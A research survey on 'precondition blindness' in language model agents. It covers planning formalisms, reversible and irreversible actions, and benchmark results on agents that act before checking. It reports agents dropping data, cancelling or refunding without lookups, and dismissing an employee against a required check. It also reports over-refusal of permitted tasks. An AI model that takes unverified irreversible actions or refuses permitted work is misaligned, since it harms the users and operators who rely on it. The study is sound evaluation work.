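# Precondition blindness and irreversible actions in language model agents

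## What are preconditions, ordering constraints and irreversible actions?

Precondition blindness is the tendency of a language model agent to change something before checking that the conditions for the change hold. An agent shows this tendency when it deletes a folder without looking inside it, or refunds a charge without checking that the customer paid it, even if nothing goes wrong. The term refers only to behaviour, not to what a model internally represents. It is not an established term, and most papers refer instead to precondition violations, premature actions or ungrounded writes.

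A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, the harness, offers it a list of tools (read a file, query a database, send an email), runs the calls that the model writes, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next call. Claude Code and Codex are well-known programming harnesses. Robots can work the same way, with tools that move an arm or a gripper. An agent's behavior always depends on both the model and the harness, so *FIRE* (2026) represents its course of action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on both. The harness also determines when checks can run. *FIRE* uses three of these points: when a prompt arrives, before each tool call, and when the agent tries to stop.

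Some tool calls only read information, while others change something. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that change an application's state or have an effect outside it. The study of practical reasoning has older terms for the two kinds, calling actions that inspect the world epistemic and actions that alter it ontic. The distinction applies to individual calls rather than to tools, since the same command-line tool can list a directory or erase it, depending on the text the model passes to it.

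### States, actions and applicability

The vocabulary of preconditions comes from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading from a starting point to a goal. In the standard definition, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, apply to language models, a planning task has a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a partial transition function

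γ : S × A ⇀ S.

The value γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s. The function γ is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and action. An action is applicable in a state exactly when γ has a value for that pair. For example, γ has no value for opening a door in a state where the door is locked. A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state left by the previous one, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. An agent commits a precondition violation when it attempts an action that is not applicable. Checking only the final state can miss a violation, since a run may include an illegal step and still reach the goal.

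STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, spells out where the values of γ come from. In the version that Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use, a state s is simply the set of facts that are true in it. Each action a carries three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts add(a) that it makes true, and the facts del(a) that it makes false. The action is applicable when pre(a) ⊆ s, and its result is

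a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Take away what the action deletes, put in what it adds, and leave everything else alone.

### Where ordering constraints come from

Many ordering constraints follow from these sets without anyone writing them down. Suppose action b needs a fact p that is false at the start and that only action a adds. Then a must come before b, and a third action that deletes p cannot run between them unless a runs again before b. Data can also impose an order. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent refunds a charge and then notifies the customer. The notification has to quote the identifier that the refund call returned, so the refund must come first. Larger workflows form a directed acyclic graph, in which some actions must wait for others and the rest may run in any order.

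Other constraints come from policy. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built around simulated customer service, includes a retail policy that requires the agent to authenticate the user, by email address or by name and zip code, before giving out information about an order. The agent must do this even if the user has already supplied a user ID. Before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes". The agent could technically look up an order first, but the shop requires this sequence.

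Policy constraints still fit the formalism, because a rule about history can become a condition on the present state if the state records that history. For example, a successful authentication can add the fact "this user is authenticated" to the state, and every call that discloses an order can have that fact as a precondition. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) allows rules to refer only to tool outputs from past steps. This restriction is sensible because a rule that had to wait for a call's own output could not stop the call.

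### False, unestablished and unenforced

A precondition can go wrong in more than one way, and the differences matter for anyone who wants to count errors or prevent them.

In the simplest case, a precondition is false when the agent acts. For example, the agent issues a refund for a duplicate charge, but the charge was not a duplicate.

A precondition can also be true although the agent never established it. Lin and colleagues write R(a) for the evidence requirements of an action a and define

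Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a.

To establish a requirement, the agent needs valid evidence about the right object, either from the task description or from an earlier observation. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 establishes nothing about charge C2, even if C2 was also for $49.99. The evidence must also still hold at the time of the action, so a balance that the agent read before someone else made a withdrawal no longer counts. If the agent refunds C2 based on evidence about C1 and C2 turns out to be refundable, the action was still premature even though the final state is correct. *PolicyGuide* (2026), using a term from Rabinovich and colleagues, calls a change a "near miss" if it was made without a prerequisite set by policy but the task still passes on its outcome.

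A premature action counts against an agent even when it turns out well, because an agent without evidence that a precondition holds has no basis for acting differently when it doesn't. The good result depended on the state the agent happened to be in. People constantly skip checks, and each check requires a call, so there is some case for skipping one when the condition almost always holds and a mistake is easy to fix. There is very little case for it when a mistake is permanent.

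A tool may also fail to enforce a precondition that is false. The formalism leaves out this case because γ is undefined for a forbidden action, whereas real software often executes the action anyway. The γ defined by the task's rules can therefore differ from the function that the environment actually computes. If both are undefined for an action, the precondition is enforced, and the failure is immediate. The agent gets an error message and a chance to try something else. If the rules leave the action undefined but the environment still computes a result, the precondition is unenforced. The call succeeds, and the failure can stay latent until somebody notices the damage.

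*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls tools that enforce their preconditions "self-enforcing" and those that don't "policy-permissive". Its example of a policy-permissive tool is one for cancelling airline reservations, which may check only that a reservation exists before marking it as cancelled, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation because of the fare class, timing, insurance or a segment already flown. A self-enforcing retail tool checks that the order is still pending and the reason is valid, and returns an error without changing anything if either check fails. Enforcement is better described for each precondition than for a whole tool, since even the airline tool enforces one condition (the reservation exists) while leaving the fare rules to the agent.

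### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action a is reversible from a state s if some sequence of actions π leads from the new state back to the old one:

π[a[s]] = s.

Faber and colleagues define a stricter notion, in which an action is uniformly S-reversible if the same sequence π, the reverse plan, undoes it from every state in a set S where the action is applicable. Two simple actions show why the set matters. Suppose one action deletes a fact f and has f as its precondition, while another adds f and has no precondition. The deletion is uniformly reversible over all states, because f must have been true and adding it back restores the old state. The addition is not, because undoing it means deleting f if f was false before, but doing nothing if f was already true. Both cases end in the same state, and no single reverse plan works for both. The same problem arises when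 someone overwrites a setting without noting its old value. Reading the setting first would have preserved the information needed to undo the change.

Reversibility also depends on which actions are available. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an effect as irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Under this definition, deleting a file from someone else's remote store is irreversible even if the store's owner keeps backups. For studying damage, it is more useful to call an action irreversible if no sequence of steps open to the agent or its operator restores what mattered in the earlier state. The words "what mattered" are needed because clocks advance and logs grow, so no real state ever returns exactly.

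Reversibility is more complicated when an action's outcome is uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on a distinction between weak reversal, where some path leads back from each possible outcome, and strong reversal, where a policy guarantees getting back, and adds costs. In its example, a shopping agent with an item in its cart places an order and wants to be able to get back to the full cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it again, at one unit of cost per step, for a total of three. If the order has shipped, returning the item costs ten and the total is twelve. But adding the item can fail when the product becomes unavailable, which sends the agent back to searching, and this loop can repeat any number of times. The cost of reversal therefore has no upper limit,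 and reversal is guaranteed only on the assumption that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes, which is doubtful if the shop has sold its last one.

Many actions have no exact inverse, but their effects can still be corrected. In database research, Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a system can undo if a transaction fails, from "real" ones, which it cannot, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of devices with real actions. Once a transaction is complete, it can only be corrected by a later one, which Gray called a compensating transaction. For example, if an employer has underpaid a worker, the remedy is a further payment. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, used this idea to build long operations from smaller transactions, so that either all of them complete or compensating transactions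 amend the part that ran.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, carry the idea over to language model agents with four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | leaves the world as it was | read a file, query a database |
| Reversible | has an exact inverse | create a file, set a flag |
| Compensable | has no inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | send an email and then a correction; book a ticket and cancel it for a fee |
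| Irreversible | has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | settle a payment; delete unique data that has no backup |

The label "idempotent" is slightly misleading, because setting a flag is also idempotent and does change the world. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* lists a sent email as irreversible, while Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable. Both classifications are defensible, because whether a sent email can be remedied depends on what it did. A follow-up email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record.

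Messages and payments are usually the problem because their effects reach beyond what the agent's software controls. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back within the transaction that contains them, from outside effects such as messages and network requests, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing, so it is not automatic even after someone has designed it. Deleting the record of a message, for example, does not retract the message.

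### An example: copy, verify, drop

Suppose an agent has to move the one million rows in a database table, `orders`, to a new table, `orders_new`. It must copy the table, verify the copy, and drop (delete) the original.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | `orders` exists; the name `orders_new` is free | `orders_new` exists; the copy is complete | the name `orders_new` is free |
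| verify | `orders` exists; `orders_new` exists | the match is confirmed, if the comparison succeeds | nothing |
| drop | `orders` exists; the copy is complete; the match is confirmed | the name `orders` is free | `orders` exists |

Verifying reads both tables without changing them, so the only fact it adds is about what the agent has observed. The order of the three steps follows from the preconditions in the table above. Copying creates the second table that verifying needs, and verifying provides the confirmation that dropping needs. An agent that drops the original before verifying the copy cannot check it afterwards, because the table it would have compared the copy against is gone.

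An ordinary database enforces only the first of the drop's three preconditions, by returning an error if the table does not exist. It has no rule connecting `orders` with `orders_new`, so it does not enforce the other two.

Now let the copy fail silently. The connection times out after 600,000 rows, the copying script swallows the error, and the agent receives the message "done". `orders_new` exists, and the copy is incomplete. What happens next depends on the check and on the database:

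| Run | State of the copy | Check before the drop | Response to the drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | complete | match confirmed | accepted | the intended state |
| Lucky | complete | none | accepted | the same tables as in the careful run, after a premature action |
| Caught | 600,000 rows | mismatch found | no drop attempted | the agent copies again |
| Unlucky | 600,000 rows | none | accepted | 400,000 rows gone; a precondition violation and a latent failure |
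| Guarded | 600,000 rows | none | rejected, because an added rule demands a recorded match | an immediate failure, with no rows lost |

The lucky and unlucky runs contain the same calls and replies. In both, the copy returns "done" and the drop returns success. The runs differ in a fact about the database that the agent never checked. In the unlucky run, people discover the loss when a customer asks about one of the missing orders, perhaps weeks later.

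The agent also has to verify the right fact. Seeing that `orders_new` exists is not enough. Comparing row counts would have caught this failure but would miss damaged values, which the agent can only find by comparing the contents or checksums. Checking a table of the same name on a test server establishes nothing about the live one. And if a new order arrives in `orders` after the comparison, the confirmation is out of date because the copy is no longer complete.

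The example also shows that whether the drop is reversible depends on what other copies of the data exist. If `orders_new` is complete, the agent can undo the drop by copying it back under the old name. If `orders_new` holds only 600,000 rows, no action on the two tables can restore the other 400,000. The precondition that the agent skipped is the one that would have made the drop reversible. If the operator has a backup from the previous night, most of the missing rows can be recovered, and only the orders that came in since then are permanently lost. Estimating reversibility before the agent acts is a research problem in its own right.

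## How often do agents act before the preconditions are met or checked?

Published rates range from about 4% of write calls to about two thirds of runs. Differences between models explain some of the spread, but much of it comes from what researchers chose to count. Planning tasks give the cleanest measurements because a program can check whether each action's preconditions held.

### Planning tasks with hidden rules

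Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 tasks in ordinary English and kept a formal model of each one hidden from the language models. The tasks cover five domains. Three are textbook problems: stacking blocks, moving balls with two grippers, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The other two, assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds, are new. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two with no solution. The shortest solution to each solvable task takes between 2 and 63 actions.

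The models attempted the tasks in two settings. Offline, a model read the description and wrote a complete plan, which a validator checked step by step. Online, it used tools that either inspected or changed the state. The first inapplicable action ended the run, but a malformed call, such as one naming an object that did not exist, only produced an error message.

Acting online should be no harder than planning offline. An agent can fetch the whole task with four calls, plan in full as it would offline, and then carry out the plan one action at a time. The study's call budget was large enough to do this with every successful offline plan. So if a model does worse online, the cause is the agent's approach to the task rather than the environment.

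The study tested four models in 1,800 runs, 1,200 offline with six prompting strategies and 600 online with three agent designs. Every model did worse online than offline. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%) offline, when prompted to reason step by step, and 16 of 40 (40%) online.

Inapplicable actions caused most of the failures in both settings. Offline, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained at least one inapplicable action, depending on the prompting strategy. Online, precondition violations ended 66% to 68% of the runs on solvable tasks across the agent designs tested. The researchers advised agents to query the state when unsure, but only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh query. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never queried the state.

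The 7.3% rate shows only that agents left a safeguard unused. These tasks are deterministic and the description gives the whole starting state, so an agent that correctly works out the effects of its own actions does not need to query the state. Offline planners could not query it at all, and they did better. The violations are firmer evidence of precondition blindness, because in each one the agent attempted an action that the current state ruled out.

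Adding a critic did not help. The critic was a separate call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action and could reject it with a reason. Violations ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it, while runs that exhausted their budget rose from 0.6% to 15%, because every rejected proposal used up a call. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so it had no new information to catch mistakes with. The result is evidence against this kind of critic, but we can infer little from it about a reviewer that can query the state. Another design, in which the agent wrote itself short lessons after malformed calls, also did no better than the basic agent.

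The models also noticed that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 runs. About nine in ten of the online runs where they missed this ended in a violation. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs.

With only 40 solvable tasks and one run per configuration, the study could not detect small differences between prompting strategies. The age of its models is a bigger limitation. The researchers chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because they do not reason at length before answering, and the prompting strategies under test date from the time of such models.

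### Reasoning models plan much better

Doubts about language models' ability to plan go back to PlanBench, an earlier test suite. Models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when researchers replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. A later suite, ACPBench, tested planning through smaller questions, such as whether an action can be taken in a given state.

Much of this no longer holds for newer models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks modelled on a 2023 planning competition and checked every plan with a validator. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's. Some had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench's block-stacking problems.

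| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same family as GPT-5, solved a tenth as many tasks. Some models already score near the maximum on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash with no outside help, and about 77% for GPT-5 mini.

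This kind of score counts only valid plans, so it does not distinguish a plan with an illegal step from a plan that misses the goal, or from no plan at all. The difference matters when an agent will execute the plan. When a classical planner fails, it returns nothing, but a language model can return an invalid plan that the agent could start carrying out.

*PlanningBench* (2026) sorted reasoning models' failed answers to planning problems by their main error. Depending on the model, wrong calculations and assignments made up 61 to 84% of failures, and omitted constraints made up 4 to 20%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, 11% of failures came from losing track of the solution as it changed, the highest share of any model.

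*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) had models write plans for tool tasks and allowed one repair. The plan was still invalid in 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. On tasks where one tool depends on a state that another must set, many plans passed validation but included extra state-changing steps or put them in the wrong order.

The offline planning result from Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues is therefore out of date for reasoning models. Their online result, on acting, may be less outdated. GPT-4o could already plan about twice as well as it acted, so better planning may not improve acting by as much. More recent evidence on acting comes from tests of tool use.

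### What agents establish before they act

Lin and colleagues built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in simulated workplaces such as customer service, infrastructure, finance and healthcare. The cases follow five protocols:

| Protocol | Cases | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgement | 86 | correctly allow, block or defer a proposed action |
| No action | 175 | complete the required investigation, then change nothing |
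| Single action | 131 | establish the evidence, then take exactly one correct action |
| Linear workflow | 132 | establish the evidence for each action and use the real results of earlier ones |
| Branching workflow | 132 | the same, in any order that the dependencies allow |

Each case lists the facts that the agent must establish before each action, but the agent never sees this list. During a run, an "Evidence Ledger" records each fact the agent obtains, the call that returned it, and the object and state it describes. When the agent attempts an action, a program compares the list with the ledger. The agent may gather the facts in any order and by different routes. Single-action cases require about 6.5 specific lookups on average.

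The researchers tested five models, each in the harness associated with its model family and again in a shared one called Inspect. These are the results for the family harnesses, in percent:

| Model and harness | Static judgement | Single-action success | Premature, among runs with an attempt | Success when the attempt came after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
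| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |

Across the ten pairs of model and harness, agents acted prematurely in 37 to 67% of single-action runs with an attempt. Eight of the ten pairs scored above 90% on static judgement. Once agents had the evidence, nine pairs acted correctly at least 93% of the time, and the tenth, DeepSeek in Inspect, did so 83% of the time. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, nearly every failure on these cases was a premature action.

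The static and interactive tests used different cases, so easier cases could explain part of the contrast. Lin and colleagues therefore reran 100 single-action cases in both forms with three of the pairs. The pairs judged correctly in 95 to 99% of cases when they were given the evidence and a proposed action, but succeeded in 28 to 52% when they had to find the evidence and construct the action themselves.

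In a further comparison, the agent received the proposed action in both forms, and only its final decision counted. The gap shrank to about 5 points for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better in the interactive form. Agents can evidently reach the right decision without satisfying the full evidence list. Some of the earlier, larger gap comes from requiring that evidence, and some from agents having to work out what to do without being prompted.

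An agent that makes five of six required lookups and then acts is counted the same as one that makes none, so a premature action here is not necessarily reckless. Many of the premature attempts may also have been the correct action, because every single-action case has one.

In the no-action cases, where acting would be wrong, agents succeeded in 34 to 73% of runs. Most failures were runs in which the agent stopped before finishing its investigation and changed nothing. Attempts to act account for at most the remaining 2 to 18% of runs, depending on the pair. Some early stops may have been sensible, since one false precondition is reason enough not to act. Agents were much less cautious when evidence was missing than when it was unfavourable. With a decisive record removed, the three pairs tested still acted in about half of runs.

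The harness also affects the premature-action rate. GLM-5.2 acted prematurely in 67% of attempts in ZCode but only 46% in Inspect. It was no more successful in Inspect, though, because it failed to act at all in 37% of runs there, compared with 1% in ZCode. The rate excludes runs without an attempt, so it can be misleadingly low when an agent often fails to act.

The result depends on the hidden lists of prerequisites being reasonable. Two annotators independently worked out the prerequisites for 120 cases before seeing those lists, and they agreed with each other on 93% of judgements about whether a requirement was necessary. In an audit of 300 runs, reviewers overturned the program's verdict on five. The checkers belonged to the research team, which is a weakness, but errors of that size could not produce premature-action rates of 37% and more.

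The near-perfect success of agents that had seen the evidence is less likely to hold in general, because the runs in which an agent finished investigating may have been the easier ones. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long company handbooks, also describes agents that ran a required check and then acted against its result. In one scenario, an agent told to dismiss an employee should have held off and escalated, but GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure in every trial the researchers examined.

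### Correct outcomes without the check

Most tests compare only the final state with the correct one, so they miss an agent that skips a check but still reaches the correct state. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) set out to count these runs in *Near-Miss*. In their main example, a customer asks to cancel a flight, gives the reservation number and says that the booking was made this morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels the flight without looking up the booking date, but the final database is correct because the customer told the truth.

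To find such cases, the researchers used ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that tests each state-changing call. They applied this code to finished runs. Whenever the code needed to look something up, they searched the earlier part of the run for any call that had returned the same information. If they found none and the run still ended in the correct state, they recorded a near miss.

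Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses made up 8 to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed anything. The most common near miss was changing a customer's flights without confirming that the new flight's status was "available". Agents also relied on the payment method stored in the old reservation, which the customer might no longer have.

Policy violations were more common than near-misses, at 12 to 22% of all runs, but a lower violation rate did not reliably mean a lower near-miss rate. GPT-5 chat had the lowest violation rate of the six models and the highest near-miss rate. A low rate of visible violations is therefore poor evidence that an agent is checking preconditions.

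The measured rate depends on the method. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex put the rate at 17 to 20%, because it often failed to find lookups that the agent had made. The researchers also added the flight-status tool that agents skipped most often, after finding that the benchmark lacked it, but they accepted a flight search as an equivalent check.

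*PolicyGuide* applied the same idea to individual calls. Its figures are for an agent built on ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between writing a reasoning step and calling a tool. In passing runs, 25% of the agent's successful state-changing calls in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks lacked a required earlier lookup.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with a baseline agent making 4.3% of its write calls before a required verification. The study tracked one prerequisite, which was the same for every write, so the agent had to remember only one rule. A flight change, by contrast, can require several separate lookups.

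### Tests of ordering and tool dependencies

Other benchmarks make one tool depend on another. In *SOPBench* (2025), an agent must call verification tools before it performs a service for a customer. The service may require one check, all of several, any of several, or a chain in which a check has its own prerequisites. Rabinovich and colleagues cite pass rates of 31 to 69% for an early version.

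Those pass rates also count refusals of permitted requests as failures, so they do not directly show how often agents act prematurely. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) grouped SOPBench tasks by their number of constraints, from 1 to 17. As the number rose, agents that had the rules in their prompt went from completing 87% of permitted tasks to 18%, because they refused too often. The planning agents described above, by contrast, almost never gave up on a solvable task. How readily agents refuse seems to depend on how the instructions present the rules.

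Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used a measure closer to the formal definition of a violation. They checked every call in a run against the tool's format, the values available so far, any explicit preconditions and the environment's response, and recorded the first call that failed. In one illustrative case, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number, but the tool needs the contact's stored identifier. The environment rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the right contact, so an ordinary test would record a success.

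GPT-5.4, run at high reasoning effort in a ReAct loop, made at least one call that could not execute in 31% of runs on a set of multi-turn function-calling tasks from the BFCL benchmark. It did so in 26% of runs on ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools share a changing state. The weaker Llama 4 Maverick did so in 63% of runs on the BFCL tasks and about 50% on ToolSandbox. Some of these calls were formatting errors, so the percentages overstate how often agents violate preconditions.

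GPT-5.4 made invalid calls in far more of its BFCL runs when it followed an unchecked plan. With the plan, 53% of runs included an invalid call, but the agent recovered from most of its errors and completed 94% of the tasks, compared with 61% without the plan. Whether the higher completion rate justifies the extra invalid calls depends on whether the environment catches them, as it did here.

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in seven simulated applications with more than 300 tools. Sending one message can require an agent to find the recipient's identifier, unblock the contact and obtain a permission. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55% of the 47 tasks, while three human volunteers averaged 94%.

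The most common serious failure was what Li and colleagues call "clean-slate" bias, in which agents acted as if the environment started out empty. For example, an agent asked to buy an item added it to the shopping cart and checked out without looking at what the cart already held, so it also bought goods left over from an earlier session.

The human volunteers also made calls that the environment rejected, 0.51 per task compared with 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, but they did far less unintended damage. For every hundred entries that a task required them to change, humans wrongly altered 0.8 others and the model altered 4.4. The gap between humans and the model was much larger for errors that the software accepted silently than for errors it rejected.

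In *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), no model completed more than 20% of tasks without breaking a constraint. This result is weak evidence of how often agents ignore preconditions, because only a minority of the 200 cases include rules about order, such as obtaining authorisation before reading certain data. Most violations involved limits on the number of tool calls or requirements on the final answer.

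### Why the rates differ

The main figures measure different things:

| Study | What counts | Do lucky outcomes count? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | runs on solvable tasks that end in an inapplicable action | no | 66–68% |
| Lin and colleagues | single-action runs with an attempt before all the evidence is in | yes | 37–67% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | runs with a change that end correctly despite a missing lookup | only these | 8–17% |
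| *PolicyGuide* | changes in passing runs that lack a required lookup | only these | 25% airline, 48% retail |
| *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* | write calls before one required verification | yes | 4.3% |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 ReAct runs with a call that cannot execute | no | 5–31% |

The definition of an error does a lot of the work. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a call as faulty when at least one condition that it assumes about the workspace is false. If φ(a) is the set of conditions that action a assumes, the faulty ones in state s are

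H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s},

and the call is faulty when this set is not empty. An agent that assumes a file exists without looking, and turns out to be right, commits no error by this standard. By the standard of Lin and colleagues, it has acted prematurely.

Such definitions can lead to very different scores for the database example from the previous section. In the lucky run, Lin and colleagues would count a premature action, Rabinovich and colleagues would count a near miss, and a scorer that relies on the database's own rules would find no error. That scorer would also pass the unlucky run, in which 400,000 rows were lost, because the database accepted every call. It would mark down only the guarded run, in which an added rule rejected the drop and no data was lost.

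Permissive tools distort real benchmarks in the same way. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-Bench, 95% of GPT-5.4's ReAct runs contained no invalid call, yet no method that Rezaeian and colleagues tried with that model completed more than 51% of the tasks. At least 44% of its ReAct runs therefore failed without making an invalid call. Some of these failures will be ordinary mistakes, but Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures they observed on τ²-Bench's airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without producing an error.

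Studies also disagree about what an agent may accept as evidence. Rabinovich and colleagues accept only the results of tool calls, not what the customer says. Lin and colleagues accept the task context if it is valid evidence for the fact in question. An agent that believes a customer about a booking date might fail under the first rule and pass under the second. A human clerk might reasonably believe the customer too, if the customer is a regular and the ticket is cheap.

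Results also depend on whether a run continues after an error. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the run at the first violation because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system. They acknowledge that merely reporting violations would favour online agents. On BFCL, the plan-following GPT-5.4 agent completed 94% of its tasks, but it could have completed at most 47% if each run had ended at its first invalid call.

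Rates per call and per run are not interchangeable either. If each write has an independent probability p of being premature, a run with n writes contains at least one premature write with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 4.3% of writes are premature and errors are independent, about 20% of runs with five writes would include at least one premature write. Real errors are not independent, since an agent that forgets a rule once will probably forget it again, so the true figure would be lower. *PolicyGuide* reports higher rates than Rabinovich and colleagues partly because it looks only at runs that passed, whereas they divide their near misses by all runs with a change, including failed ones.

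How a study counts lucky outcomes, in which the agent skips a check but the condition happens to hold, can affect the reported rate most of all. Suppose an agent skips a check in 40% of its runs, and the condition is false in one in twenty of those. A study of premature action would report 40% and a study of violations 2%, and both would be correct. The 2% will hold only if the condition remains as rarely false as it was during the test. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a clinic's booking assistant that grants a discount to anyone who mentions being a Gold member. This does no harm while patients are honest, but once they learn that the assistant doesn't check, every patient who lies gets the wrong price.

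## Why do agents skip the check?

Agents may skip the check for at least five reasons. An agent may not know the precondition, or it may lose track of whether the precondition holds. It may assume the contents of something it has not read. It may favour carrying out the request over asking whether it should. Or its training may have rewarded finished tasks regardless of how it finished them. Several of these can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Experiments that change one feature of a task can help tell them apart.

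| Explanation | What should help if it is true | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not know the precondition | supplying the rule or the facts | experiments, mostly against it |
| It loses track of the state | repeating what it has already seen, just before it acts | labelled failures and small experiments |
| It assumes what it has not read | making it read more | labelled failures and experiments with added instructions |
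| It favours carrying out the request | making "no change" an acceptable outcome | experiments with reworded instructions, with mixed results |
| Training rewards finished tasks | changing the rewards | conjecture |

### Do agents know what to check?

On SafeActBench, agents given the available evidence usually judge a proposed action correctly, including when a fact they need is missing. Lin and colleagues made three variants of each of 33 tasks: one where the proposed action was valid, one where it contained a wrong detail, and one where a decisive record was missing and the agent should defer. Given the proposed action and the available evidence, GLM-5.2 in ZCode answered 94 of the 99 variants correctly. Its five errors could all have been on variants with a missing record, so it correctly deferred on at least 28 of those 33.

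An agent could pass this test and still be unable to work out for itself what to look up. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues required agents to write down the open questions that could change their action, look up the answers, and state the evidence for their decision. Single-action success rose from 53% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, from 59% to 79% for Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code, and from 60% to 66% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. These agents could evidently identify more of the preconditions than they normally checked. GLM-5.2 in ZCode fell from 32% to 28%, so it may have trouble working out what to check. Success on branching workflows fell by more than 25 points for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the procedure doesn't help with every kind of task.

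### Acting without a decisive record

Lin and colleagues also tested what agents do when a necessary fact is unavailable. They took 43 single-action cases and removed one decisive record from each, so that no search could establish the precondition. They then varied what the agent saw. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness, GLM-5.2 in ZCode, and Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code. The table shows the number of cases in which each agent acted.

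| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Also a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Also an urgent tone in the task | 18 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 23 of 42 |
| Also the relevant tool results, supplied in advance | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Also a claim by the requester that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

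Removing the record reduced action by 37 to 45 percentage points, but agents still acted in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that would have held the missing record, and all three agents called that tool more often than when the record was there. These calls may have been for a different record, so they don't prove that the agent noticed the record was missing, but "skipping the check" is still too simple a description of many of these failures.

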